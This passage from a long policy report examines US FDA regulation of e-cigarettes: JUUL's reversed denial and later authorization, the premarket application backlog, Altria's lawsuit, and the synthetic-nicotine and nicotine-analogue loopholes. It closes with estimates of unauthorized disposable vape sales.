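The menthol pods have ranges because the FDA lacked the data to determine whether some of their chemicals cause cancer. The upper figure in each range applies if they do. For the tobacco pods, the agency left such chemicals out, reasoning that they would not change the product's risk category. The tobacco figures could therefore be too low, and the menthol pods may not be safer, as they appear to be in the table.

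The FDA never resolved its concern about leaching. Two chemicals were migrating into the liquid as it aged, and chemists had to revise their identification of one during the review. JUUL said that less than 3% of either chemical passed into the aerosol. The FDA found the experiments behind that figure invalid and assumed that all of both chemicals did. On that assumption, a user's exposure would exceed several thresholds that toxicologists use for poorly studied substances. The reviewers found no study suggesting that the two chemicals cause harm, but they also had no data to rule it out. They concluded that JUUL was still likely to be less harmful than cigarettes because it gives off much less of the chemicals known to be toxic.

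In 2022 the FDA treated missing data on leaching as a reason to refuse authorization, but in 2025 it treated an unresolved gap in the leaching data as a limitation and weighed it against the benefit to smokers. The 2025 approach suits a standard that compares risks and benefits, and it might have led to a different decision in 2022.

The FDA also relied on a study in which smokers switched entirely to JUUL for six days. Levels of twelve markers of smoke exposure in their blood and urine fell about as much as in people who stopped smoking altogether. The study had 340 major departures from its protocol. At two sites, which had enrolled more than half of the participants, inspectors found poor records and could not verify the main results. The reviewers still accepted the conclusion because published research supported it.

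### The switching data

The FDA's case for a benefit to smokers rested mainly on ADJUSST, a cohort study that followed adults for two years after they bought a JUUL. Using modeling, the agency estimated that 38.4% to 46.6% of people using the tobacco pods with 5% nicotine switched completely away from cigarettes, compared with 44.1% to 51.9% of people using the menthol pods of the same strength. The ranges reflect different ways of handling people who dropped out. The FDA extended the results to the 3% pods because they deliver nicotine similarly.

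After adjustment for differences between the groups, menthol users were 11% to 15% more likely to switch, or about five or six extra switchers for every hundred users. The FDA called this "moderately beneficial" and enough to outweigh menthol's greater risk to young people, which gave other applicants a rare indication of how much added benefit was enough. The advantage was larger, at 22% to 28%, among people who smoked non-menthol cigarettes. Among menthol smokers, who would be expected to benefit most from a menthol pod, the agency found no advantage in either ADJUSST or the published research.

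The FDA compared these switching rates with the 5% to 6% of smokers who quit unaided and the 8% to 9% who quit with nicotine replacement such as gum or patches. That comparison overstates JUUL's advantage, because people who buy an e-cigarette may already be more inclined to give up cigarettes than the average smoker, and two years gives them a long time to quit. In a national survey that the FDA cites in the same document, 20.0% of smokers who did not vape and 30.9% of those who did had stopped smoking about two years later.

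JUUL's randomized trial partly avoids this problem because the company assigned the product to smokers instead of waiting for them to buy it. After 12 months, 17.9% of those given tobacco pods reported not smoking for the past 30 days. This is less than half the cohort's lowest estimate, but about three times the rate for unaided quitting. The trial could not show whether menthol worked better, because participants in the flavored group chose among eight flavors. The menthol authorization therefore depends on the cohort, in which users had also picked their own flavor.

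The review also found that JUUL is about as addictive as cigarettes for experienced users, which makes it a better substitute for cigarettes but a greater danger to teenagers who try it. In a 2024 survey, 12.6% of students who vaped had used JUUL in the past month, and 3.2% called it their usual brand.

### On sale throughout

JUUL stayed on sale throughout, although the stays did not authorize it. The FDA (2024) rescinded the denial order and returned the applications to pending status. For the next 13 months, JUUL was in the same position as other unauthorized products with pending applications.

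JUUL nevertheless came close to filing for bankruptcy after the denial, according to Reuters' *US FDA approves Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes* (2025), and its market share fell. CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026) puts its settlements with governments and private plaintiffs over teenage use at roughly $3 billion and reports that it laid off hundreds of employees. JUUL's withdrawal of mango, mint and other flavors in 2019 also contributed to its decline, since those flavors had brought in most of its sales.

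The company also had to keep selling an old device, because any significant redesign would have needed its own FDA order. JUUL2 is the first new version it may sell in the United States since the original launch. The device's age-verification lock is optional. The FDA had relied on a lock to authorize Glas's fruit flavors, but it authorized JUUL2's menthol pod because of the pod's added benefit to smokers. The FDA announced that after six weeks, 19.9% to 34.6% of those using the tobacco pod had stopped smoking, compared with 28.4% to 49.3% of those using menthol. The gap is much wider than in ADJUSST, but six weeks is too short to show who will go back to cigarettes. JUUL now plans to apply for flavors beyond tobacco and menthol, and the lock may matter more for those applications.

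### Error, pressure or slowness?

National Law Review called the 2025 authorization a "dramatic shift". One explanation is that the FDA made a mistake in 2022 and corrected it. The agency suspended its order after 12 days, saying that some scientific issues needed more review, which suggests it was not confident in its work. There is also some evidence that it could miss material. By JUUL's account, the agency's scientists did not consider a November 2023 submission before they wrote to the company in June 2024, and the FDA considered it only in the final round.

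The file the FDA authorized in 2025 was different from the one it had denied in 2022, so the authorization does not prove that the denial was wrong. By 2025 the file included a broader cancer assessment, new laboratory tests and further analysis of the data on smokers switching to JUUL. The agency still considered the cancer assessment in the original file incomplete.

Another explanation is that the FDA backed down because it feared losing in court. The FDA said that it rescinded the denial partly because of "new case law" from other manufacturers' lawsuits, without naming any decision. Five months earlier, the full Fifth Circuit had ruled against the agency in a case about flavored liquids. Withdrawing the order also let the FDA avoid a ruling on whether its toxicology had been sound. Fear of losing explains the rescission better than the authorization. The Supreme Court had largely vindicated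 the FDA by April 2025, three months before the agency authorized JUUL, and the lead reviewer recommended the authorization in a 92-page document. In a letter posted by the U.S. Senate (2025), critics in Congress still expressed "alarm" that the FDA had authorized the brand that "ignited" youth vaping.

The dates best fit a slow and uneven process. The FDA denied JUUL's application on toxicology grounds two years before it had written its method for assessing the cancer risk of e-cigarettes, and it was still amending that method a week before the review was signed. When the FDA asked JUUL for the missing information in June 2024, the company answered in 12 weeks. Requesting that information in 2022 instead of denying the application would have kept the product on sale, as happened despite the denial, and would have avoided a lawsuit.

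Three internal documents could show which of these explanations is best: the toxicology review of June 16, 2022, the record of the internal review that began that July, and a memo of June 4, 2024, on how the agency's approach to toxicology had changed. If reviewers missed relevant data that JUUL had already submitted, the denial was an error. If the scientists still thought the denial was sound in 2024 and lawyers or managers withdrew it, litigation is the better explanation. If the scientists had come to think that they could not answer the question with their old tests, the agency was learning slowly.

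Another possibility is that the FDA used toxicology as a pretext to remove a notorious brand. It had authorized a rival, NJOY Daily, only 13 days before it refused JUUL. If NJOY's application had similar gaps on genotoxicity and leaching, the agency held JUUL to a stricter standard. The suspicion would be much weaker if NJOY had supplied the data missing from JUUL's application.

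## Could the FDA review the applications it received?

JUUL waited almost five years for its authorization, and much less contentious products also waited years. By the court's deadline of September 9, 2020, the FDA had received applications for nearly 6.7 million e-cigarette products. Of the 2,151 submissions that contained them, 1,959 arrived in the last nine days. These figures come from *The Food and Drug Administration Needs to Improve the Premarket Tobacco Application* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department.

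The FDA had less work than the number of products suggests. Each combination of flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size counts as a separate product, and a company can include thousands of them in one submission. More than 500 companies had products under review, according to GovCIO Media's *FDA Responds to Tobacco Application Spikes*. One company accounted for about 4.5 million products, or two-thirds of the total, according to RTTNews' *FDA Takes Action on 93% of Deemed New Tobacco Product Applications*. After the deadline, a single company applied for about 17 million more.

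The table's left column tracks the applications that met the deadline. The right column sums the yearly counts in the FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics* (2025) and also includes later applications, many of them for synthetic nicotine products.

| Outcome | Received by September 9, 2020 (status in October 2022) | Received October 2019 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,677,152 | 26.6 million |
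| Refused at acceptance | 221,646 | 19.8 million |
| Refused at filing | 5,091,129 | 5.2 million |
| Denied | 1,230,298 | 1.5 million |
| Authorized | 23 | 39 |
| Closed because opened in error | 80,265 | 81,000 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 663 | 2,600 |
| No decision yet | 53,128 | roughly 150,000 |

The two largest submissions heavily affect the figures in both columns. The FDA refused the one covering 4.5 million products at the filing stage because required contents were missing, and it rejected the one covering 17 million at the acceptance stage in February 2023. Excluding the 4.5 million products, denial was the most common outcome for applications that met the deadline, at about 56%. Most of those denials resulted from the quick check for comparative studies that the FDA began in the summer of 2021.

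Very few products got a full scientific review. Over the six years in the right-hand column, the FDA sent deficiency letters, like those JUUL received during its review, for only about 1,100 e-cigarette products.

In 2023 the FDA announced that it had made determinations on more than 99% of the 26 million products submitted. The figure is accurate, but counting submissions measures the reviewers' work better than counting products. In October 2022, fewer than 1% of the products from the 2020 deadline were still pending, but they belonged to 449 submissions, about a fifth of the total.

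### When do the 180 days begin?

The Tobacco Control Act gives the FDA 180 days from "receipt of an application" to decide. For applications that met the 2020 deadline, the agency started the 180 days only when scientific review began, because it considered the limit almost impossible to meet otherwise. That review has two rounds. Specialists in fields such as chemistry, toxicology and epidemiology first read the application and list its deficiencies. The company generally has up to 180 days to answer, and the specialists then check its answers. The FDA did not count the time between rounds toward its own 180 days.

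Even on this generous count, the agency missed the limit for all 15 authorized products the auditors examined. The audit does not name the three manufacturers, but the dates of two of the orders are the same as those for Vuse Solo and NJOY Ace.

Other cases come from Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by Helix, which makes on! nicotine pouches, and NJOY, which makes e-cigarettes. Both are subsidiaries of the tobacco company Altria.

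| Products | Days to a decision | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 in the audit | 483 to 633 | Start of scientific review, without the time between rounds |
| The same 15 | 680 to 887 | Start of scientific review, with that time included |
| NJOY Ace and Daily | 777 to 1,564 | Submission |
| Six flavored on! pouches | 678 | Submission |
| Six on! PLUS pouches | 361 | Second submission |
| Original on! pouches | More than 2,270, with no decision by September 2026 | Submission |

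The 361-day decision, which the FDA announced as "completing review in record time", came 543 days after Helix first applied for those pouches. The agency took 179 days to refuse the first application, solely because it included an outdated version of an administrative form. Helix resubmitted it three days later, and the 361 days are counted from that resubmission.

### Fees and reviewers

Tobacco companies pay for the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products through user fees. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has fixed the yearly total at $712 million since fiscal 2019, with no adjustment for inflation. The law divides this sum among makers and importers of cigarettes, cigars, smokeless tobacco, pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco. E-cigarette makers pay no user fees, although their products account for nearly all premarket applications. In several budget requests from fiscal 2020 onward,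 the executive branch asked Congress to let the FDA charge them too and to raise the total by about $100 million. Congress had done neither by the end of 2024.

The auditors blamed the backlog on hiring rather than money. The center's Office of Science, which reviews the applications, had 330 employees in the fall of 2019. It then received direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the normal federal hiring process, and grew to 543 employees in two years. After the authority expired, the office hired 62 people in a year and lost 61. In September 2022 it had 544 employees, 156 short of its goal.

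The center could not have reviewed every application in full, even at its target staffing level. In a pilot study before the deadline, it assigned 14 lead reviewers to one application and gave them 40 days. Most did not finish on time, and all were concerned that the period was too short. If each of the 2,151 submissions had taken 14 people 40 days, all 544 employees working on nothing else would have needed about six years. This estimate is rough because one person can work on several applications at once and many submissions were too poor to need a full review. But six years is so far above 180 days that a few hundred more scientists would not have been enough.

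In its reply to the audit, the FDA agreed to seek direct-hire authority again and to write a plan for clearing the backlog. In February 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General's page on the audit still listed both recommendations as open.

By then the government had started to shrink the FDA. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs, and on April 1 it removed Brian King as director of the tobacco center. Company fees pay for the center, so cutting its staff does not save taxpayers money.

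The effect of the cuts on reviews is hard to isolate. In fiscal 2025, which was half over when King left, the FDA denied 187,071 e-cigarette products, three times as many as the year before, but only 361 products passed the filing check, down from 64,827. A smaller staff might produce this pattern, because denying an application that is missing a study takes less time than evaluating a complete one. The yearly figures do not show whether the number of products passing the filing check began to fall before the cuts.

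### The Reagan-Udall evaluation

Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, asked for an outside evaluation of the tobacco center in July 2022. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, convened a panel of independent experts. The panel collected comments online, held three days of virtual meetings and interviewed current and former staff, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Reagan-Udall Foundation Recommends Improvements to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (2023). This was a good way to learn what staff, companies and health groups thought was wrong, but it could not measure how much each problem slowed the reviews.

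The panel issued its report that December, making 15 recommendations. It found that the center had struggled as a regulator partly because of its own policy choices, and that both staff and companies had difficulty applying its rules on product review. The panel asked the center to tell applicants more clearly what it required and, according to the California news station KION, to produce a five-year strategic plan.

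The FDA promised to act on all 15. The center held a public meeting on applications in October 2023, published a strategic plan that December, and posted some internal memos on how its scientists judge evidence. Several of its other promises to the auditors were about management, such as appointing a coordinator for premarket applications.

Some health advocates thought the evaluation was too easy on the industry. Truth Initiative's *Reagan Udall Foundation Evaluation Statement* (2022) blamed many of the center's difficulties on tobacco companies' lawsuits and lobbying. Lawsuits take up an agency's time, and companies had by then brought dozens over denials. But the companies' lawsuits cannot explain the rush of applications in September 2020, which resulted from a case that health organizations had won.

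### What changed in 2026

At the February 2026 roundtable, Walters and other FDA scientists described faults they kept finding in applications: laboratory methods that nobody had shown to work for e-liquids, certificates that gave results without units, and manufacturing descriptions that left out steps. Each of these can lead to a deficiency letter and another round of review.

Applicants can avoid repeating work in two ways. A supplier can give the FDA a confidential master file on a flavor formula, which any number of applicants can then cite with the supplier's permission. A company can also reuse test results from a similar product if it explains why they apply, which the agency calls bridging. Both should help most with the kind of application the FDA received in large numbers in 2020, in which hundreds of liquids differ only in flavor or strength.

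On May 7, a day before it announced its new enforcement policy, the FDA said that for the "first time in years" applications no longer had to queue for acceptance review. It also planned to streamline filing reviews. When only some products in a submission are ready for an order, it will separate them so they need not wait for the rest, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Announces Measures to Accelerate Tobacco Product* (2026), a summary by the regulatory consultancy Freyr Solutions.

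An agency can also clear a backlog by turning applications away. In the year to September 2025, the FDA refused to accept applications for 169,391 e-cigarette products and accepted them for 15,666. Many of the refusals may have been justified, but a company that reapplies after a refusal has to start the process again, as Helix did.

The FDA had also tried to speed up scientific review. In September 2025 it began a pilot program for nicotine pouches in which reviewers and companies communicated more often. The program led to the six on! PLUS authorizations in December 2025. But the FDA had predicted decisions on all of the products by then, and in September 2026 it still had not decided on the strongest pouches, which contain 12 milligrams of nicotine. In May 2026 it had said it would add no more products to the program.

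### Altria's lawsuit

Helix and NJOY sued on September 2, 2026, in Lubbock, Texas, together with two local liquor retailers and a trade association for shops and filling stations. They want the court to strike down the FDA's 2021 rule on premarket applications, which sets out what an application must contain and how the agency reviews it. One manufacturer, commenting on the proposed version of the rule, counted nearly 100 items of required information, which it said was significantly more than for a prescription drug.

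The companies' main complaint is about when the FDA's 180-day review period begins. Under the rule, it begins when the agency has the last piece of information it needs to complete the application, often samples of the product. But companies may not send samples until the FDA has accepted the application and asked for them, so the agency can delay the start of its own deadline. Acceptance alone took 321 days for one group of on! pouches.

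The complaint claims at one point that the statute does not mention samples, but elsewhere quotes the provision that lets the FDA require them. The agency can reasonably argue that an application without required samples is incomplete. It is harder to justify refusing samples at the outset, which Altria had offered in 2019, and then counting their absence against the applicant. The FDA refused them to spare companies the cost of sending samples it might not need, but it also told companies to expect a request.

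The companies are less convincing when they blame the rule for the delays. The FDA issued it in October 2021, a year after the surge of applications. Helix had applied for its original pouches in May 2020, and NJOY must have applied for the first Ace products by March 2020, judging from the complaint's count of days. The complaint also puts the current backlog at "millions" of applications in one place and about 130,000 in another. The lower figure fits the FDA's data much better, but it is also uncertain because Altria's lawyers calculated it by subtracting one very large total from another, and the FDA's *Tobacco Product Applications* states that its counts are accurate only to within about 10%.

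The companies also want an order that would stop the FDA from enforcing the premarket requirement against any Helix or NJOY product whose application has waited more than 180 days. The order would let them sell these products because the agency was late. Congress did not write that remedy into the law for premarket applications, but without such a remedy, a company has little protection against an agency that never decides.

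### Too few reviewers, or too many bad applications?

Bulk filing accounts for most of the applications. E-cigarette makers paid no application fee, and adding another thousand flavor combinations to a submission cost little if the company did no studies of them. Under the court's order, a timely application could protect a product from FDA enforcement for up to a year, so even a company with little hope of authorization had a good reason to apply for everything it sold.

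The FDA's demand for evidence mattered less. Demanding strong studies should discourage weak applicants if they know about the demand in advance. If companies had known in 2020 that flavored products would need a comparison with tobacco flavor, some would probably have dropped most of their flavors or run a study on a few. Others would have filed anyway to gain the extra year.

Bulk filing does not explain why complete applications took so long. The FDA closed most of the bulk filings without evaluating their science. The first authorized products had entered scientific review before the September 2020 rush, yet the second round of review alone took some of their reviewers more than a year. New filings later fell sharply, to 3,127 e-cigarette products in fiscal 2024, but the agency was still missing its deadline in 2026.

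A shortage of reviewers accounts for part of that delay. Inexperience also contributed, since the FDA told the auditors that its early decisions needed extra care because they set precedents. Inexperience should matter less as precedents accumulate. The pouch program suggests that the process itself is also slow, because reviews took twice the legal time limit even for a small group of products that had priority and whose makers were in frequent contact with reviewers.

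More money would therefore solve only part of the problem. A yearly levy on e-cigarette makers could pay for scientists, but it would not discourage bulk filing unless the charge rose with the number of products. The May 2026 enforcement policy removes some of the incentive to file empty applications in bulk, because an application must now pass a filing review before it protects a product. But serious applicants must also wait for that review, and the FDA has declined to set itself a deadline for completing it.

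## How did synthetic nicotine escape the law, and how was the gap closed?

A company had to seek FDA review only if it was selling a tobacco product. The 2009 Act, as quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, defined this as "any product made or derived from tobacco that is intended for human consumption". E-cigarettes contain no tobacco leaf, but the Act covered them because manufacturers extracted their nicotine from tobacco. A company that used laboratory-made nicotine could therefore argue that it needed no authorization.

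No court had tested that argument. The definition also covered any "component, part, or accessory" of a tobacco product. This gave the FDA a possible case against a bottle of synthetic-nicotine liquid, since a customer might use it in a device that also ran on tobacco-derived e-liquid, but a much weaker case against a sealed disposable. A chemistry paper, *Analysis and differentiation of tobacco-derived and synthetic nicotine products*, described "significant regulatory ambiguity" on the point.

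The FDA could also have tried to regulate synthetic nicotine as a drug. *Sottera* concerned nicotine from tobacco, so the ruling did not obviously protect nicotine from other sources. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids asked the agency to take this approach in September 2021, according to Vaping360, which thought it would expose the FDA to risky lawsuits. If the FDA had done so and won, the products would have had to leave the market until they met the standard for medicines. The agency instead waited for Congress to act.

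### Making nicotine without tobacco

Chemists can build nicotine from simpler industrial chemicals. The molecule has two mirror-image forms, called S and R. More than 99% of the nicotine in tobacco plants is the S form. The simplest synthesis produces the two in equal amounts, and the R form has a weaker effect on the brain's nicotine receptors. A manufacturer can remove the R form or avoid making it, but either adds cost.

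This limits the most obvious test, which compares the amounts of S and R nicotine. A laboratory that finds equal amounts can conclude that the nicotine is synthetic, but nearly pure S nicotine could have come from either source. Traces of other tobacco chemicals suggest that the nicotine came from a plant, though thorough purification can remove them. Carbon-14 is a better guide because plants absorb this radioactive form of carbon from the air, whereas petroleum is so old that its carbon-14 has decayed. Nicotine made largely from petrochemicals therefore contains less carbon-14 than nicotine from tobacco, but measuring the difference takes specialized equipment.

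Shopkeepers and inspectors could not tell from a label whether nicotine was synthetic, and sellers had a financial reason to mislabel it. Synthetic nicotine cost more than nicotine extracted from tobacco, but claiming to use it could spare a company the premarket application. A dishonest seller could have avoided both expenses by labeling ordinary nicotine "tobacco-free".

Makers also promoted synthetic nicotine as purer, because nicotine from tobacco leaves may carry contaminants, some of them carcinogenic. But the nicotine itself is chemically identical and similarly addictive, as *An Assessment of Vape Shop Products in California* points out.

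### Puff Bar leaves and returns

Puff Bar, a brand of flavored disposable e-cigarettes, grew popular while the FDA was concentrating on flavored cartridges. In July 2020 the agency told the company to take its products off the market because they had no authorization. Puff Bar returned to the market in February 2021 with what the company called synthetic nicotine. The company claimed to be exempt from federal and state laws on nicotine from tobacco, according to *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog*.

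A national survey in 2022 found that Puff Bar was the e-cigarette brand young people used most. Students answered the survey between January and May, when companies could still sell synthetic-nicotine products without an FDA order. Puff Bar had reached first place after the FDA told the company to take it off the market. The only change the company claimed to have made was a switch to synthetic nicotine, which a teenager would have been unlikely to notice.

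The FDA's mass denials in late summer 2021 gave many more companies a reason to copy Puff Bar. If the agency had refused a mango liquid, its maker could try to relaunch it with synthetic nicotine. The FDA later said that reports of manufacturers making this switch had shown a "critical need" to clarify its authority.

### The amendment of March 2022

A House bill of December 2021 proposed to extend the FDA's tobacco authority to all nicotine. Some tobacco-control advocates worried that reopening the Tobacco Control Act could attract amendments they did not want. Congress eventually put similar language into a $1.5 trillion spending bill. Vaping360 reported that neither chamber held hearings or debate on the nicotine provision. President Biden signed the spending bill on March 15, 2022, and the definition of a tobacco product now also includes any product "containing nicotine from any source".

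Congress wrote the transition into the law:

| Date in 2022 | Effect on synthetic-nicotine products |
|---|---|
| April 14 | The FDA's authority begins |
| May 14 | Last day to apply for a product already on sale |
| July 13 | End of the grace period, after which every product needs an FDA order |

The grace period did not cover a product if the FDA had already refused a version of it made with tobacco-derived nicotine. Without this exclusion, a company could have sold a denied flavor lawfully for another few months by switching it to synthetic nicotine.

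The grace period ended 60 days after the application deadline. That was a third of the FDA's statutory review time, so hardly any applicant could expect a decision before the period ended. Congress had in effect decided to remove the whole category from the legal market and let products back one at a time, which the FDA had declined to do with e-cigarettes in 2016. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network (2022) and other groups wrote to the agency two days before the May deadline, urging it not to allow any delays.

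More than 200 companies applied for nearly one million products. According to the FDA's *Regulation and Enforcement of Non-Tobacco Nicotine (NTN) Products*, the agency refused to accept applications for more than 926,000 of them and accepted just over 9,500, about 1% of the total. By October 2023, the FDA had made determinations on over 98% and had authorized none. The short deadline partly explains the poor quality of the applications, because a company that began a six-month switching trial on the day Biden signed the bill could not have finished it by May 14.

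The FDA sent its first warning letters over synthetic nicotine as the grace period ended. On August 1 it sent 17 more, to manufacturers that had never applied for authorization, according to an FDA update that month. By mid-October it had warned more than 60 manufacturers, including Puff Bar's. The amendment removed the basis for claiming that these products were legal, but unauthorized disposables continued to sell in large numbers.

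### One more methyl group

Congress had dealt with the source of nicotine but did not change its definition. Scientific American's *Vape Additives that Mimic Nicotine Are Potent—and Largely Unregulated* explains that US law defines nicotine as one named chemical. A nicotine analogue is a different chemical with a similar structure that acts on some of the same receptors in the brain. The most common is 6-methyl nicotine, nicotine with one extra methyl group (a carbon atom bonded to three hydrogens).

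Tobacco plants contain 6-methyl nicotine at roughly one ten-thousandth of the level of nicotine, according to *6-Methylnicotine in e-cigarettes* (2026), an opinion by BfR, Germany's federal risk assessment institute. Manufacturers synthesize it, so it is not derived from tobacco, and the law does not treat it as nicotine.

Regulators had some warning. Cigarette companies began studying nicotine analogues in the 1970s, and Philip Morris ran a Nicotine Analog Program. Truth Initiative's *What are nicotine analogs?* attributes the industry's interest partly to the possibility that analogues would let it evade future rules on nicotine. The World Health Organization had also warned that manufacturers might use analogues to get around laws that mention only nicotine.

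One of the first American products was Spree Bar, a flavored e-cigarette containing 6-methyl nicotine under the trade name Metatine. It came from Charlie's Holdings, the company whose denied products went back into FDA review in November 2026. Other companies put analogues in pouches, and one advertised a "NON addictive Nicotine alternative that still gives you a buzz!", as quoted in Tobacco Law Blog's *California and Denver Impose New Restrictions on Nicotine Analog Products* (2025). *Marketing of nicotinamide as nicotine replacement in electronic cigarettes and smokeless tobacco* reports that sellers have also marketed related products containing nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, as exempt from premarket review.

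Redesigning a product to make it legal had commercial value, even though many sellers ignored the law with few consequences. Spree Bar told retailers on its website that its products escaped nicotine taxes in many states and were legal in nearly all fifty. Another brand advertised that Californians could buy its flavored pouches despite the state's restrictions. In Tobacco Reporter's *Former Top Cop Warns of Chinese Exploiting Vape Loophole* (2026), a former deputy director of the federal firearms and tobacco bureau said that Chinese manufacturers have since adopted the substitute, keeping branding and flavors similar to those of their nicotine vapes.

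### What is known about 6-methyl nicotine

The worrying evidence comes from animal and cell studies. *Introduction of nicotine analogue containing oral pouch products in the United States* reports that, in preclinical studies, 6-methyl nicotine was at least three times as potent as nicotine at producing characteristic behaviors and was lethal at a smaller dose. A 2025 study of human bronchial cells, described in blue News' *Worse than nicotine*, found that vapor containing the analogue damaged the cells more than ordinary nicotine vapor did.

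Nobody has established what this means for people who use the products. BfR judged in February 2026 that the data were insufficient. Independent tests have found that some products contain less of the analogue than their labels state, so users cannot tell how much they are taking, and a more potent chemical does not necessarily make a more addictive e-cigarette. The claim that analogues are not addictive is no better supported. Truth Initiative found no evidence that 6-methyl nicotine is safer or less addictive than nicotine.

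An applicant for premarket authorization would have to fill these gaps with its own toxicology and addiction studies. A company avoids that duty by changing one group of atoms in the molecule, even though this is when the least is known about what it sells.

### The FDA asks Congress again

Altria wrote to the FDA about 6-methyl nicotine on May 9, 2024, Carrier Management (2024) reported. The company had a commercial interest because it had already lost sales to illegal disposable e-cigarettes. The FDA told Reuters that year that it was reviewing the data.

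Truth Initiative argues that the FDA already has the power it needs, because the legal definition of a drug includes articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Lawyers at Tobacco Law Blog agreed that the agency could use drug law against products with therapeutic claims, but expected it to wait for Congress if sellers made no such claims. The promise of a "buzz" seems fairly plain evidence that a product is intended to affect the body, even though it is not a medical claim. A company could still reply that Congress has kept recreational nicotine products out of drug law, and that a close substitute should be treated the same way. The FDA has apparently preferred to avoid this dispute.

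In April 2026 the FDA asked Congress to define "nicotine analog" and to regulate products containing one much like other tobacco products. It told Congress that analogues "can be more potent, addictive, and cytotoxic [toxic to cells] than nicotine", a firm claim given how little research there is on people. In *FDA’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals*, Karst (2026) counts the request among 27 legislative proposals in the agency's budget document. In late 2026 analogues were still outside the FDA's tobacco rules.

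Robert Jackler, a Stanford professor who studies tobacco marketing, doubts that the proposal would be a clear gain. He suggests that large American tobacco companies could then develop their own analogue products while the law shut out their Chinese competitors. The American companies would still have to meet the public health standard, but they can afford the studies. His objection concerns who would benefit and is not evidence that leaving analogues unreviewed is safer.

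States acted sooner. California's ban on flavored tobacco products has covered analogues since January 1, 2025, and Denver passed a similar ordinance. Neither applies to unflavored products. Indiana has banned all sales of analogue products. According to the North Carolina General Assembly's *2026 Appropriations Act* (2026), the state added a definition of analogues to its tax law on October 1, 2026, and that definition and the state's product directory together in effect ban retail sales of vapor products containing analogues. Iowa's definitions change in January 2027.

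### How long each gap stayed open

| Substitute | On the market | Change in the law | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic nicotine | Puff Bar, February 2021 | Federal law signed March 2022, grace period over in July 2022 | 13 months to the signature, 17 to the end of lawful sales |
| 6-methyl nicotine | By May 2024 | California's flavor ban, January 2025 | Under 8 months |
| 6-methyl nicotine | By May 2024 | No federal change by late 2026 | More than 30 months so far |

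These times are minimums, because smaller brands had sold synthetic nicotine for years before Puff Bar made the gap hard to ignore, and Altria was writing about products that already existed.

Both substitutions worked because people who vape want the effect of nicotine, and the law defined the product by features they did not care about. Companies could change the source of the nicotine when Congress defined the product by source, and the molecule itself once Congress defined it by molecule. If Congress bans only the current analogue by name, companies will have others to try that might keep the effect.

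A definition based on effect or use is harder to design around. The federal statute on mail-order sales of e-cigarettes already has one. It covers any device that delivers "nicotine, flavor, or any other substance" in an aerosol, so it applied to Spree Bar without amendment. Indiana Code's *Sale of nicotine analogue products* (2026) covers substances that resemble nicotine in structure and effect, and those that a seller represents as having a similar effect on the central nervous system. Read literally, the second part could include a caffeine pouch advertised as giving the same lift as nicotine, unless another provision exempts it. Such a law gives honest companies less certainty about what it covers, and an enforcement agency may need expert evidence on a chemical that few scientists have studied.

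Congress could instead let the FDA add new substances by regulation. The agency's current deeming power covers only products that already meet the statutory definition. A wider power would not guarantee faster action, since Congress acted on synthetic nicotine much faster than the FDA had acted on e-cigarettes.

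## Why do illegal disposable vapes still sell?

By August 2026 the FDA had authorized no disposables in fruit, candy or dessert flavors, but gas stations and vape shops across the country openly sold thousands of them.

### How large is the unauthorized market?

The most detailed estimate comes from checkout scanner data. *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) compared products sold over four weeks at convenience stores, gas stations, grocers, drugstores and other chains with the FDA's list of authorized products. Unauthorized products accounted for 69.4% of the money spent. The remaining 30.6% includes 8.1 percentage points for products that matched the list on brand, strength and volume but only roughly on flavor or device model. The researchers counted these as authorized because a manufacturer may relabel a product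 without telling the public. If all of those matches were wrong, the unauthorized share would be 77.5%. The data also exclude vape shops, tobacco stores and websites, where illegal products are probably more common.

Unauthorized sales include more than Chinese disposables. Disposables made up a little under three-fifths of unauthorized sales in these stores, and nearly all the rest were refill cartridges. Many of those were probably R.J. Reynolds's menthol Vuse cartridges, which the FDA has refused to authorize. The Fifth Circuit (2026), in its NicQuid ruling, vacated the FDA's denials for a group of companies that included Breeze Smoke, another top seller.

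The CDC Foundation, where Schoute and her colleagues work, also tracks units. Gromov (2026) reports in *New E-cigarette Sales Data from CDC Foundation's Monitoring Tobacco Project* that the tracked stores sold 18.3 million e-cigarette units a month by March 2026. Disposables made up 10.6 million of these, or 57.7%, although they had brought in only 41.7% of revenue in December. The two shares differ partly because a unit can be one disposable or a pack of cartridges.

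British American Tobacco, which owns R.J. Reynolds, estimates that unauthorized devices account for about 70% of all US vape sales and are worth £7 billion a year, according to AsiaOne's *Authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes in the US* (2026), a Reuters story. That share is almost the same as the scanner estimate, which is a little surprising because the company's figure is meant to include vape shops. The company may define the category differently, for example by leaving out menthol cartridges like its own. It also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to illegal competitors.

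Trade records suggest a much larger supply. HealthDay's *Crackdown on Vapes Falling Short, Report Finds* (2026) cites a calculation by Steven Xu, who studies e-cigarettes at the University of Waterloo, that the about 3 million vapes seized in 2024 equaled 4% of one month of China's e-cigarette exports to the United States. If he was counting units, China was shipping about 75 million a month, seven times the number of disposables that scanners now record. Vape shops and online sellers must account for some of the difference. But 75 million is too high an estimate of monthly sales of illegal disposables, because export figures can also include cartridges, parts, goods for lawful brands and unsold stock.

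The authorized share more than doubled from March 2024, when Truth Initiative put it at 13.7%, to December 2025. JUUL's existing products began to count as authorized when the FDA authorized them in July 2025, so the increase overstates how many customers gave up illegal products. Counting looser matches as authorized may also have raised the December 2025 figure.

### Which products do young people use?

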